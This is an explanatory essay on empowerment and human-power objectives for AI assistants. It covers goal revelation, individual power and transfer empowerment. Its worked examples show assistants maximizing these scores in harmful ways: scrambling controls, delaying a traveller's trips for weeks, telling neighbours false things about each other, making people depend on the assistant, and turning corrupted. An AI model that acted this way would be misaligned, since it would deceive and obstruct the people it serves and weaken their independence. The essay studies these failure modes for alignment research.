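An observer who knows the wiring can infer the person's goal from the result equally well whether or not the wires are swapped. Mutual information depends on how much the outcomes differ between goals, and swapping the wires only changes which outcomes go with which goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of goals and any rearrangement of the results. If pursuing one goal never achieved another by accident before the rearrangement, every goal whose result has moved becomes unattainable. They conclude that no function of goal revelation can guarantee any chance of attaining a goal. The same is true of any other statistic that stays the same when goals and results are matched differently, so a better estimator or a longer horizon would not help.

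An assistant that maximizes goal revelation is indifferent between correct and scrambled controls, so small differences in reliability decide which it chooses. A swapped device that works 95% of the time scores 0.95 bits and beats a correct one that works 90% of the time. The danger is greatest when the assistant learns from scratch what each command should do. It can match four commands to four results in 24 ways, all with the same score. One of them is right, and nine get every command wrong. The 26 letters of a keyboard can be matched to their results in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways.

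The same blind spot affects a proposal for monitoring assistants in use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor on goal revelation that a company could estimate from records of interactions. It compares p, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, with q, how often an interaction would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list:

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

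For both versions of the device, q is 0.45, since 90% of uses produce one of the two results. The correctly wired device has p = 0.9 and a floor of 0.65 bits. The swapped device has p = 0 and a floor of 0.86 bits, because never attaining the goal is further from chance than attaining it 90% of the time. So the monitor would report a higher guaranteed score for the device that never does what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the sign of p − q shows which way the results depart from chance. Anyone using the monitor should look at p directly.

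### Relying on people to adapt

The proof assumes that the person keeps acting as before when the controls are scrambled. But people usually notice when a control does the wrong thing. If the hot and cold taps in a hotel room are swapped, guests soon learn to use them. One could therefore argue that scrambled controls matter only until people get used to them.

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) describes this problem in interfaces that learn what a user's commands mean. It points out that randomly rearranging a keyboard doesn't change the mutual information between keys and characters, since each key still types exactly one character. To fix this, the paper adds the term from the medicine example, which relies on people giving noisier commands when an interface confuses them.

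But noisier commands don't necessarily lower the total. On a keyboard, as with the two medicines, the result identifies the command, so the score is the variety of the keys pressed. Based on letter frequencies, English typing has about 4.2 bits of variety per letter. A confused person who hits the 26 letter keys at random produces 4.7 bits per letter, so a confusing layout could get a higher score.

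The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Reddy and colleagues first analysed over 540,000 time steps of recorded data, in which people had typed or steered a simulated robot arm with their eyes, or played Lunar Lander with a keyboard. In four of the five settings, people tended to perform better with interfaces that had higher scores. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. In one set of lander data, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The copilot had prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over where the craft ended up. When they measured influence over the end of the game instead, the correlation became positive. They could tell which delay between command and outcome worked only because they had the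 players' true results, which somebody designing an interface for an unknown task would not have. They call this the main limit on the method's generality.

They then asked 12 people to move a cursor to targets while the program rotated the mouse's direction by some angle. In one phase, each person used five random angles for ten attempts each. In the other, the program searched for the angle with the highest score, trying at most 30. People reached the targets substantially faster with the angles the program found, and the score correlated closely with their performance (rank correlation 0.87). Participants also agreed more strongly that the system improved over time (5.83 on a seven-point scale, against 3.33 for the random angles). They rated their feeling of control higher too (4.92 against 4.08), but this difference was not significant.

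The program usually chose an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. At 0 degrees the mouse is ordinary. At 180 degrees it moves the cursor in exactly the opposite direction, which is a scrambled control in the sense of the proof. Participants could adapt to the reversed mouse. One said they just did the opposite of what they would normally do, and that 90 degrees was the hardest. So maximizing the score seems to have produced controls that people could learn, which is useful, but the score didn't distinguish controls that do what people expect from controls that do the reverse. The program may have avoided other angles because people using badly rotated mice sometimes got stuck at the edge of the screen. There the cursor stops moving, so the next state no longer reveals the command and the score falls.

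In a final test, the first author learned to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 rounds, he could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed. This shows that the method can work with more complicated commands, at least for an expert who understands the method.

A later system sends information in the other direction, from the machine to the person. *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) describes coloured lights that guide someone to a lost phone. The lights learn to show blue when the phone is on the right and red when it is on the left, but the person reads them the other way round and walks away from the phone. The phone's position can still be worked out exactly from the person's movements, so the score is at its maximum. Christie and Losey acknowledge this and rely on the person to notice and change their interpretation. Their simulated people did so by adopting, after each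 round, whichever reading of the signals would have worked best in recent rounds. In a test along a single line, they ended up closer to the phone on average than with any of the other methods. In an online study with 37 real participants, people also found the phone more accurately with the learned signals.

In both experiments, people saw the result within seconds, lost nothing by making a mistake, and could try again. Selling a house has none of these features, and someone who chooses a pension fund may learn only decades later that the form had the options reversed. People also need the controls to stay the same for long enough to adapt to them. If the assistant changes what the controls do every night and the state records the current mapping, goal revelation can be at its maximum every day even though the person never learns to use the controls.

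### Controls a person cannot understand

Capacity also counts results that the person would never find out how to produce, as Cannell's cryptocurrency example showed. Goal revelation partly corrects this fault. Heitzig and Potham note that capacity does not account for human limits, and infer that an assistant maximizing it would offer people as many options as possible.

They illustrate this with a menu on which each item leads to a different outcome. A noisily rational person wants one of the items, and each item is equally likely to be the one the person wants. Suppose the person is 100 times as likely to pick that item as any particular other item.

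| Items on the menu | Capacity (bits) | Chance of getting the wanted item | Goal revelation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 92% | 2.65 |
| 30 | 4.91 | 78% | 3.05 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 50% | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 9% | 0.47 |

Capacity and realized influence both rise without limit as the menu grows. They are equal here because the person is equally likely to end up with any item. With 1,000 items, 9.50 of the 9.97 bits come from mistaken picks. Goal revelation is highest at about 27 items, where the person gets what they want roughly four times in five. An assistant that maximized goal revelation would keep the menu short.

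This measure works only if the assistant's model of the person is accurate. If the model describes someone who never makes mistakes, the measure rises as the person gets more options, just as channel capacity does.

It also works only for people who know they are confused, or at least act like it. Someone using the wrong manual for a machine will consistently and confidently choose a different setting for each goal. Goal revelation will then be at its maximum, even though every result is wrong. The added term in *First Contact* doesn't detect this either, since the person's commands are not noisy.

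### How often the scores disagree

All these examples are constructed, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the scores in 1,000 random worlds of 50 states each. Each state offers eight actions and five possible outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities, and the interaction lasts one step. The person wants one of the outcomes and takes the action most likely to produce it. The researchers then identified the state with the highest score in each world.

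Average capacity over the 50,000 states was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation was 0.497 and the average floor was 0.274. The order the theorem predicts held in every state. Capacity and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the worlds, and goal revelation and the floor were in 41.8%.

Two random picks from 50 states would coincide only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare these figures to a coin flip. When the two scores were highest in different states, both states usually rated highly on each score. The state with the most goal revelation had, on average, more capacity than 98% of the states in its world. The agreement was weaker in worlds with more actions and outcomes, where the scores have more ways to differ.

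Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's design favours agreement between the measures. The random worlds contain no trivial outcomes or scrambled controls, and the person knows the true probabilities. The person never acts on a whim or makes a slip, so realized influence equals goal revelation in every state. In these worlds, an assistant that maximized capacity would serve the person fairly well. Adding trivial outcomes can reduce the agreement between capacity and goal revelation to zero, and scrambling the controls can do the same to the agreement between goal revelation and the floor.

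## Measuring which goals a person can attain

Goal revelation gives working and scrambled controls the same score because its formula has no term for whether the person got what they wanted. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025), proposes a score based on whether people can get what they want, an algorithm for learning it and a small experiment. The score was inspired by the *capability approach* to welfare, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. A revision published in August 2026 derives more of the score from axioms and leaves out the experiment.

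### The chance of attaining one goal

A goal, in this framework, is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in room 2. The person's *attainment capability* for a goal is the discounted probability that they would reach it if they pursued it. It follows a recursion:

$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if the interaction has ended without } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,C(s',g)\,] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

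The average is over the next state s′, which depends on what the person does when pursuing g, what the assistant does, and chance. The discount γ_h lies between 0 and 1 and makes later attainment worth less.

Suppose a door sticks half the time, the person has two tries, and γ_h is 0.9. Before the last try, their capability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Before the first, it is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 0.65. This is lower than the undiscounted probability of getting through, 0.75, because γ_h discounts each try.

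As with goal revelation, the assistant needs a model of how the person would act under each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal they have. The model can include the person's habits, mistakes and false beliefs, so a goal that only a flawless planner could reach gets a low capability.

Heitzig and Potham list six requirements for any measure of capability. For example, it must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, it must be below 1 until the goal is attained, and it must depend on the future only through the capabilities the person might have at the next step. They prove that these requirements lead to a recursion that averages some increasing function of the next capabilities, but the requirements don't determine which function. A rule that counted a 50% chance of immediate success as 0.71 instead of 0.5 would also satisfy all six (before discounting). Heitzig and Potham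 say they picked the plain average because it is the simplest.

### Combining all the goals

Individual power combines the capabilities for every goal in the family:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. Here the axioms determine more of the formula:

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Goals have no special labels, more capability for any goal raises the score, and goals that are the same in two situations don't affect which one ranks higher | A sum over goals of some function of each capability |
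| Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing | The function is 0 at 0 |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | The function curves upwards |
| Multiplying every capability by the same factor never changes which of two situations ranks higher | The function is a power, with ζ above 1 |
| The scores of two unconnected worlds add up | The logarithm |

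The exponent ζ controls how much reliability counts. Suppose a person has two buttons, and each leads to one of its own two outcomes with equal probability. With ζ = 1 they have 1 bit, the same as someone with two buttons that always work. With ζ = 2 they have 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scores symmetric. Full control over k outcomes then scores log₂ k, and having k equally likely outcomes whatever the person does scores −log₂ k. This symmetry is a reason to choose 2, but the axioms allow any value above 1.

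The reliability requirement can reward an assistant for lowering a person's average chance of success. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of attaining either of two goals, which gives a score of −1 bit with ζ = 2. If the assistant makes one goal 80% attainable and the other impossible, the score rises to −0.64 bits, although the average chance of success falls to 40%. An assistant maximizing this score would make the change even without knowing which goal the person wants, and so could make that goal impossible.

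Heitzig and Potham also require the goal family to cover every state, so that at least one goal is always already met and individual power is never negative. They set this requirement aside in their own one-step comparisons, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop it. Without it, a person who can attain no goals scores minus infinity.

### Switches, stairs and swapped wires

The table applies individual power, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, to the examples from earlier sections. The only goals are the ones the examples mention.

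| Arrangement | Empowerment (bits) | Chance of attaining each goal | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, four doors open | 3.70 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Hall, doors blocked, seven switches working | 9.00 | 0% | −∞ |
| Sale follows the homeowner's decision | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sale follows her first foot on the stairs | 1.00 | 50% | −1.00 |
| Medicines with labels | 1.00 | 99% | 0.97 |
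| Medicines without labels | 1.00 | 50% | −1.00 |
| Device wired correctly | 0.90 | 90% | 0.70 |
| Device with wires swapped | 0.90 | 0% | −∞ |

In every pair, the arrangement that serves the person has the higher individual power. With coverage, "being in the hall" would also count as a goal, and the hall scores would be 2.32 and 0 bits, in the same order. Adding more switches makes no difference, since no goal involves them.

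Partly scrambled controls get intermediate scores. Of the 24 ways to match four commands to four results, the correct one scores 2 bits, the six with two commands right score 1 bit, the eight with one right score 0, and the nine with none right score minus infinity. An assistant that is still learning what the commands mean therefore raises its score by getting more of them right, unlike one that maximizes goal revelation.

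The swapped device scores badly only if the person in the assistant's model keeps using it as before. If the modeled person notices the swap and reverses their commands, the device scores the same as a correctly wired one. This seems the right way to treat the hotel taps, but the model then has to be right about how quickly people adapt.

The switches drop out of the measure only because someone left them out of the goal family. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider avoiding that choice by treating every possible continuation from the current state as a goal. In the hall, with three steps and no discounting, the measure is then about 9.2 bits with the switches working and 4.8 with the doors open, so the assistant would again block the doors.

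### When individual power exceeds empowerment

Heitzig and Potham compare the two scores for a person who makes one choice before the interaction ends. They prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment if each outcome is a goal on its own, the person always picks the action most likely to bring about the outcome they want, and ζ is 1.

Channel capacity can't exceed individual power. To prove this, let Z be the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability that any action gives each outcome. Individual power is then log₂ Z. Dividing each of those highest probabilities by Z gives a distribution q over outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as q does, so the KL divergence of each action's outcome distribution from q is at most log₂ Z bits. For any choice of q, channel capacity is at most the largest of these divergences, so it can't exceed log₂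 Z.

For the switch that fails one time in ten, individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.53 bits. The gap was also large in the random worlds of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, where individual power averaged 1.23 bits and empowerment averaged 0.59 bits.

When ζ is above 1, Heitzig and Potham prove a weaker result, that individual power is at least the highest value a person can achieve for mutual information minus (ζ − 1) times the remaining uncertainty about the outcome. Individual power can therefore fall below ordinary capacity. A switch that fails three times in ten has a capacity of 0.12 bits but, with ζ = 2, an individual power of −0.03.

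The inequality can also fail when the person makes mistakes. Suppose someone at the four-button panel presses the button they want 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The panel's capacity is still 2 bits, but their individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂ 2.8 ≈ 1.49.

Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold over several steps for a suitable goal family, but they haven't proved it. The inequality fails in the hall with blocked doors if only the rooms count as goals.

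### Offering a shorter menu

Individual power also limits how long an assistant would make the menu from the previous section. Suppose the person's reliability, β, is 3, so that they are e³, or about 20, times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. With k items, their chance of getting what they want is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), and individual power is

$$I = \log_2 k \;-\; \zeta\,\log_2\frac{e^{\beta}+k-1}{e^{\beta}}.$$

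With ζ = 2:

| Items | Capacity (bits) | Chance of getting the wanted item | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 17% | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 2% | −1.36 |

The maximum is at (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, or about 19. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant will avoid overwhelming people with options.

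Maximizing individual power avoids the thousand-item menu but still leads to many mistakes. At the menu length that maximizes it, the person gets what they want with a probability of roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, however competent they are. For ζ = 2, that is about half. The assistant offers a more reliable person a longer menu, so they still fail about half the time. For the person in the previous section, who was 100 times as likely to pick the wanted item, goal revelation was highest at about 27 items, with a success rate of four in five. Individual power with ζ = 2 is highest at 99 items. A designer who wants a success rate of four in five would have to set ζ to about 5.

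The best length is also sensitive to errors in the model of the person. If β is 3 but the assistant assumes 5, it only slightly overestimates how often the person would choose correctly between two items, at 99.3% instead of 95.3%. But it would then offer 147 items, and the person would choose the right one 12% of the time.

### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham next consider a person who wants the assistant to do either A or B and who slips 10% of the time. The assistant first commits to acting only after the person has given the same order k times in a row, counting the original order and k − 1 confirmations. If the answers don't all match, they start again. The person ends up with the wrong action only if they slip k times in one round. Each order or confirmation takes one step, and the discount γ_h is 0.99. In this model the person's capability for either goal is

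$$C_k = \frac{\gamma_h^k\,(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)},$$

where ε is the rate of slips.

| Matching orders required | Wrong action in the end | Average steps | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The best choice is two orders, so the assistant asks back once. A third order would remove most of the remaining mistakes, but these are so few that the delay outweighs the benefit. Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that the assistant asks back twice with these numbers, and the 2026 version corrects this to once. They also find that the best number of confirmations can rise and then fall as the person becomes more prone to slips, because very careless people often fail to confirm orders that were right.

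According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant that maximizes capacity would have no reason to ask the person before acting, since capacity ignores the person's mistakes. Individual power takes mistakes into account, but not how much they matter. If the person makes mistakes equally often in both cases, the assistant in this model asks once before selling a house and once before switching off a lamp. It could treat the two cases differently only because of their effects on the person's later power, and the proposition excludes those effects by assuming that the assistant considers only the present.

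### Making commitments

The labels on the medicine bottles raise individual power from −1 to 0.97 bits without adding any options. Information about the assistant itself has the same effect. If a household robot has two unlabelled buttons, one to make it fetch coffee and one to make it call a taxi, a person who has to guess attains either goal half the time, and their individual power is −1 bit. Labelling the buttons truthfully raises it to 1 bit, and the robot doesn't have to know whether the person wants coffee or a taxi.

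Heitzig and Potham prove a general version for one perfectly rational person. They assume that the assistant can commit at the start to any fixed plan, that the person thinks it might take any action it hasn't ruled out, and that the person's goals don't concern whether it makes a commitment. Committing to the plan it would have followed anyway is then at least as good for the assistant as committing to another plan or to none. The assistant behaves the same way, but the person can now plan around its behaviour, which usually strictly raises their capability.

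The 2025 version obtained the incentive differently, by having the assistant model a person who expects the worst action the assistant hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham explained that they assumed this to encourage commitments, not because people think that way. The 2026 theorem's assumption is more natural, but it requires a person who can understand and use a complete description of the assistant's plan. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that for any complicated plan, the assistant would have to choose what to communicate.

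Heitzig and Potham sketch a procedure, which they haven't tested, for an assistant that has a few buttons and can label each with a plan. The assistant starts with one randomly chosen goal per button. It then alternates between finding the best plan for each button's goals and moving every goal in the family to the button that serves it best, until little changes. The person presses whichever button suits their goal. The result is an assistant that follows instructions, with the set of instructions chosen to cover as many goals as possible.

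### Adding up over several people

The hardest question about the bystanders was how to weigh one person's influence against another's. Heitzig and Potham combine everybody's individual power as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where the sum runs over people h, and ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. Several of the axioms resemble those for combining goals. People have no special labels, for example, and those whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which one ranks higher. The important difference is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must raise the score. Within one person's goals, the formula favours concentration on what they can already do well. Between people, it favours equality.

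With two people and ξ = 1:

| Power of A (bits) | Power of B (bits) | Plain sum | Aggregate power P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | just below 0 |

An assistant that maximized the plain sum would take away A's last choice to give B 20 bits. With the aggregate, no gain to B can make up for that loss. In general, the loss of one person's last bit outweighs any gains to k others who start with one bit each, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea of minimal individual rights. The trade-offs are milder when people have many options. If two people have the same large number of options and the first loses one, the second must gain at least two to compensate. If the second person starts with twice as many as the first, they must gain at least five.

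The protection of a person's last choice weakens as the number of people grows. With ξ = 1 and three people who have one bit each, the assistant could reduce one of them to zero if the other two each ended up with more than two bits. Ruling out such trades among eight billion people would require a ξ of about 33, and then almost nothing would count except the power of the least powerful person.

Under one axiom, adding an infinitely powerful person leaves the score unchanged, so adding a very powerful person barely changes it. The aggregate score therefore doesn't penalize one person becoming enormously powerful, as long as everyone else can still attain their own goals. Heitzig and Potham note that they haven't studied people's ability to affect each other's power.

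The formula also behaves oddly when the number of people changes. One person with one bit gives P = 1, and adding a second person with one bit lowers P to 0. The framework keeps the set of people fixed, so an assistant can't raise P by removing people from the model. A designer who lets people enter and leave the model would have to change the formula. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics to arise in very large settings.

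### Adding up over time

The assistant also has to weigh power now against power later. In the version that is easiest to compute, it tries to keep the following sum small:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_r^{\,t}\;2^{-\eta P(s_t)},$$

where γ_r is the assistant's own discount and η > 0 penalizes periods in which people have little power. The axioms allow three forms at this stage, and Heitzig and Potham choose this one because they want power to be spread evenly over time. They then have the assistant maximize *softly*, choosing better actions more often but not always, to limit the damage if the score or the model is wrong.

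They argue that the assistant will eventually obey an order, since otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal. But "eventually" can be a long time. Take the traveller with a single ticket to one of eight towns, and let the goals be to be at home or in any of the towns. At home, all nine goals are open. After the trip only one goal holds, for good, so their power is zero on every later day. With ζ = 2, ξ = η = 1, γ_h = 0.99 and γ_r = 0.9, cancelling a share of the departures has these effects:

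| Departures cancelled | Capability for each town | Power while at home (bits) | Sum to keep small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 3.14 | 9.11 |
| Nine in ten | 0.91 | 2.93 | 5.43 |
| 98 in 100 | 0.66 | 2.18 | 3.40 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 9.40 |

The assistant maximizes capability by cancelling about 98 departures in 100, so the traveller waits 50 mornings on average. An assistant that maximized empowerment with the same discount of 0.9 left the traveller alone. Cancellations reduce empowerment quickly because they make today's choice unreliable, but they reduce capability slowly because a trip taken next month keeps most of its value.

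The result depends on the model including the days after the trip. If the model ends when the traveller leaves, the assistant does best by not interfering. The proposition about confirmations doesn't cover cases like this one, because it uses a game that ends once the assistant has obeyed and an assistant with no concern for the future.

### Proofs, conjectures and one experiment

The results on menus, confirmations and commitments, and another on buttons that pause or destroy the assistant, are propositions about toy worlds with one person. Heitzig and Potham call them somewhat informal and give more precise versions in an appendix. They assume that the assistant knows the world and the person's error rate exactly.

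They also hypothesise several other behaviours, without formal analysis. They expect the assistant to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, because people who expect others to follow a norm plan accordingly. They expect it to share resources equally between two people, unless power rises very steeply with resources, and to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believes that they most probably won't.

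Not all the hypotheses are reassuring. An assistant that does research might gain more power than the people it helps, because only it can understand some of the findings. It might also give people false beliefs about one another. If two neighbours would each keep a shared path clear only if they expected the other to do so, and neither expects it, the assistant could raise both their scores by telling each that the other is reliable. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and how others behave. The penalty would be needed because accurate beliefs raise the score only where they help people attain goals.

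The 2025 experiment is the only test of the objective in either version. In a small simulated grid, a locked door separated a person from the rest of the space. Only the robot could fetch the key and open the door, and it didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach. Every open cell was a possible goal. In the first phase of training, the robot learned how the person would act under each goal. In the second, it learned the person's capabilities and its own policy together. Heitzig and Potham expected the first phase to converge reliably but were less sure of the second. They ran the training five times with different random seeds, using ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

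The experiment shows that an assistant can learn a sequence of helpful steps from this score alone, at least in one tiny world. It did not compare the method with any other, and it used one simulated person, with no menus and no orders to confirm. Since every cell was a goal, an assistant that maximized empowerment would also have had reason to fetch the key.

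## Influence that runs through the assistant

Individual power depends on which goals a person can attain, but not on whether they need the assistant to attain them. Suppose a locked door separates a person from the other rooms of a building, and a robot has the only key. The robot can unlock the door and move away, so that the person can go anywhere without its help. Or it can unlock the door whenever the person comes near and lock it again behind them. If this causes no delay, the person can reach every room just as reliably, so their individual power is the same, even though they would be stuck if the robot broke down.

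### Why the scores ignore the route

All the measures so far hold the assistant's behaviour fixed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over it to get the person's channel, and the resulting probabilities are the same whether a door opens because it has no lock or because the assistant unlocks it. Control the person has only through the assistant therefore counts as much as direct control.

Adding goals doesn't fix this, because goal revelation and attainment capability use the same averaged probabilities. The calculation varies the person's behaviour with the goal but holds the assistant's policy fixed, so it leaves out what the person could attain if that policy changed.

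Suppose the four doors in the hall have springs that pull them shut. The assistant can wedge them open once, or hold them open with motors that it has to run at every step.

| How the doors stay open | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Individual power (bits) | Individual power if the assistant stops (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedges | 3.70 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Motors | 3.70 | 2 | 2 | −∞ |

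A small advantage can therefore decide which option the assistant chooses. If a fifth room has a door too heavy to wedge, the assistant will use the motors. The assistant can also remove means that the person already has without lowering its score. For example, if someone can cook, and can also order the same meals through the assistant just as quickly, the assistant could throw out the stove.

Dependence is often worthwhile, and people gladly depend on surgeons and electricity companies, but it carries risks that the scores leave out. The company that runs the assistant can raise the price, withdraw the service or change what the assistant agrees to do. A binding commitment of the kind Heitzig and Potham describe would prevent some of these changes, but not a breakdown.

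### When the assistant might fail

In an invented example of the trade-off, a person under arrangement A can bring about any of 16 outcomes with the assistant's help, but only one without it. Under arrangement B, they can bring about 12 outcomes with the assistant and 4 without it. Each outcome is certain once they choose it, and each counts as a goal, so empowerment equals individual power. If the possibility of the assistant failing is ignored, empowerment is higher under A (4 bits) than under B (3.58 bits).

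Suppose the assistant fails with probability f, and the person finds out before choosing. One way to average over failure and success is to take the expected number of bits. Another is to average the penalty 2^(−bits) and prefer the arrangement with the lower average. Heitzig and Potham's sum over time uses this penalty when ξ and η are both 1. The penalty is 1 for someone with no choices and only 1/16 for someone with four bits, so the average mostly reflects how bad the worst case is.

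| Chance of failure | A: expected bits | B: expected bits | A: average penalty | B: average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 3.58 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 3.96 | 3.57 | 0.072 | 0.085 |
| 3% | 3.88 | 3.54 | 0.091 | 0.088 |
| 10% | 3.60 | 3.43 | 0.156 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 3.27 | 0.250 | 0.117 |

B has more expected bits when 3.58(1 − f) + 2f is greater than 4(1 − f), which happens when the failure chance f is above about 17%. B has a lower average penalty when (1 − f)/12 + f/4 is less than (1 − f)/16 + f, which happens when f is above 1/37, or about 3%. If ξη is 2 instead of 1, the penalty threshold falls to about 0.3%.

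The timing of the failure also matters. Suppose the assistant fails only after the person has chosen, and the person then gets what they wanted only if it was one of the outcomes available without help. Individual power with ζ = 2 is log₂(15(1 − f)² + 1) for A and log₂(8(1 − f)² + 4) for B, so B scores higher only when f is above 35%. Measuring individual power at a single moment therefore gives little protection against dependence, even when the model includes failures. Most of the protection comes from also counting the time afterwards, when the person has to manage without the assistant.

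### Building failure into the assistant's model

Heitzig and Potham propose a repair along these lines in an appendix. The designer wraps the world model that the assistant plans with in another model, which adds a chance at every step that the assistant stops acting, either for a while or for good. They expect this to discourage the assistant from making people depend too much on its presence.

If failure is permanent and has probability δ at each step, the failed states get γ_rδ/(1 − γ_r) times as much weight in the assistant's sum as the working ones. With γ_r = 0.99, the assistant switches from A to B once δ passes about 1 in 3,600. Heitzig and Potham suggest a much higher δ, above 1 − γ_r, which here means more than 1% per step. The failed states then get about half the total weight or more.

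A rate that high serves to make the assistant cautious, and few designers would believe it as a forecast. But at 1% per step, the assistant would rather give someone nine outcomes with or without its help than 4,096 with its help and four without. Most people would probably take the 4,096 if the assistant were reliable. The designer has to choose the rate, and so has to judge how much of the person's independence to trade for how much help.

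A useful side effect of the repair is that the assistant has to leave people better able to cope. The wrapper fixes the failure rate, so the assistant can't lower it by guarding itself more carefully. But the assistant will do this correctly only if its model also predicts how people's abilities change. If it assumes that someone who hasn't cooked for ten years can still cook, it will overestimate what they could do without it.

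Heitzig and Potham also consider an assistant that turns against people. They add a flag to the state that records whether the assistant has become corrupted, which happens permanently with a small chance at each step. While the flag is set, the assistant's score for human power changes sign, so in the model it tries to take power away from people. An uncorrupted assistant therefore plans for a hostile successor and has a reason to limit the damage that successor could do.

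The sign change doesn't quite preserve the original objective. When the uncorrupted assistant looks ahead to a corrupted period, the signs flip twice, and the resulting sum gives most weight to the moments when people have the most power instead of the least. Suppose a corrupted period lasts two steps, η is 1, and we ignore the discount. Giving people 4 bits and then 0 scores 4.09, while giving them 2 bits in each step scores 3. Without corruption, the scores are −0.09 and 1, so the order is reversed. A designer who used the flag would have to correct this, for example by having the uncorrupted assistant evaluate the corrupted period with the ordinary penalty.

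### Rewarding the connection itself

Other objectives do take account of the connection between an assistant and a person, and one family of them comes from video games. Many games include a companion, a character that the computer controls and that fights alongside the player. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a companion that needs no rules written for a particular game. They wanted it to keep the player alive, to help with the player's goals, and to preserve itself so that it could go on helping. At each turn, it takes the action with the highest expected value of

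$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{companion}} + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{transfer}}.$$

The usual measures are the player's empowerment and the companion's empowerment. *Transfer empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later perceives.

The transfer term is needed because player empowerment alone can leave the companion without direction. If the companion is several rooms away and looks only two turns ahead, nothing it does will affect the player's options, so all its actions look equally good. Transfer empowerment gives it a reason to stay where it can affect the player. In one scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and death would reduce the player's empowerment to zero. The player's empowerment is highest if the companion shoots the enemy at close range or steps in front of the bullet. The evidence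 is qualitative, since Guckelsberger and colleagues describe what the companion does in scenes designed to test each of its duties.

But transfer empowerment measures the companion's influence over the player, and that influence can be harmful. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) uses the same framework to drive an enemy. The enemy maximizes its own empowerment (weight 0.5) and minimizes the player's (−0.5), but its transfer empowerment still has a positive weight (0.1), because an enemy, like a companion, has to be close to the player to affect them.

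The transfer empowerment term could directly reward an assistant for making someone dependent on it. With the companion's weights, one bit of transfer empowerment counts as much as 0.6 bits of the player's own empowerment. If an assistant became someone's only source of news and could choose which of 16 stories they saw, it would gain 4 bits of transfer empowerment, enough to offset a loss of up to 2.4 bits of the person's own empowerment.

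Salge and Polani's proposal for robots included a term for the channel in the opposite direction, from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. This term avoids rewarding control over the person. But because the channel ends at the robot's sensors, the term can be high for a robot that hears every order perfectly and carries out none of them.

### Influence over what the assistant will do

If much of a person's influence runs through an assistant, it matters whether the person can change the assistant. Alex Turner proposed a measure of this in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). The essay informally calls an AI *corrigible* if it lets people modify it and doesn't manipulate them. Turner wanted to measure degrees of corrigibility, because an AI that people can redirect to only one new behaviour is less corrigible than one they can redirect to several.

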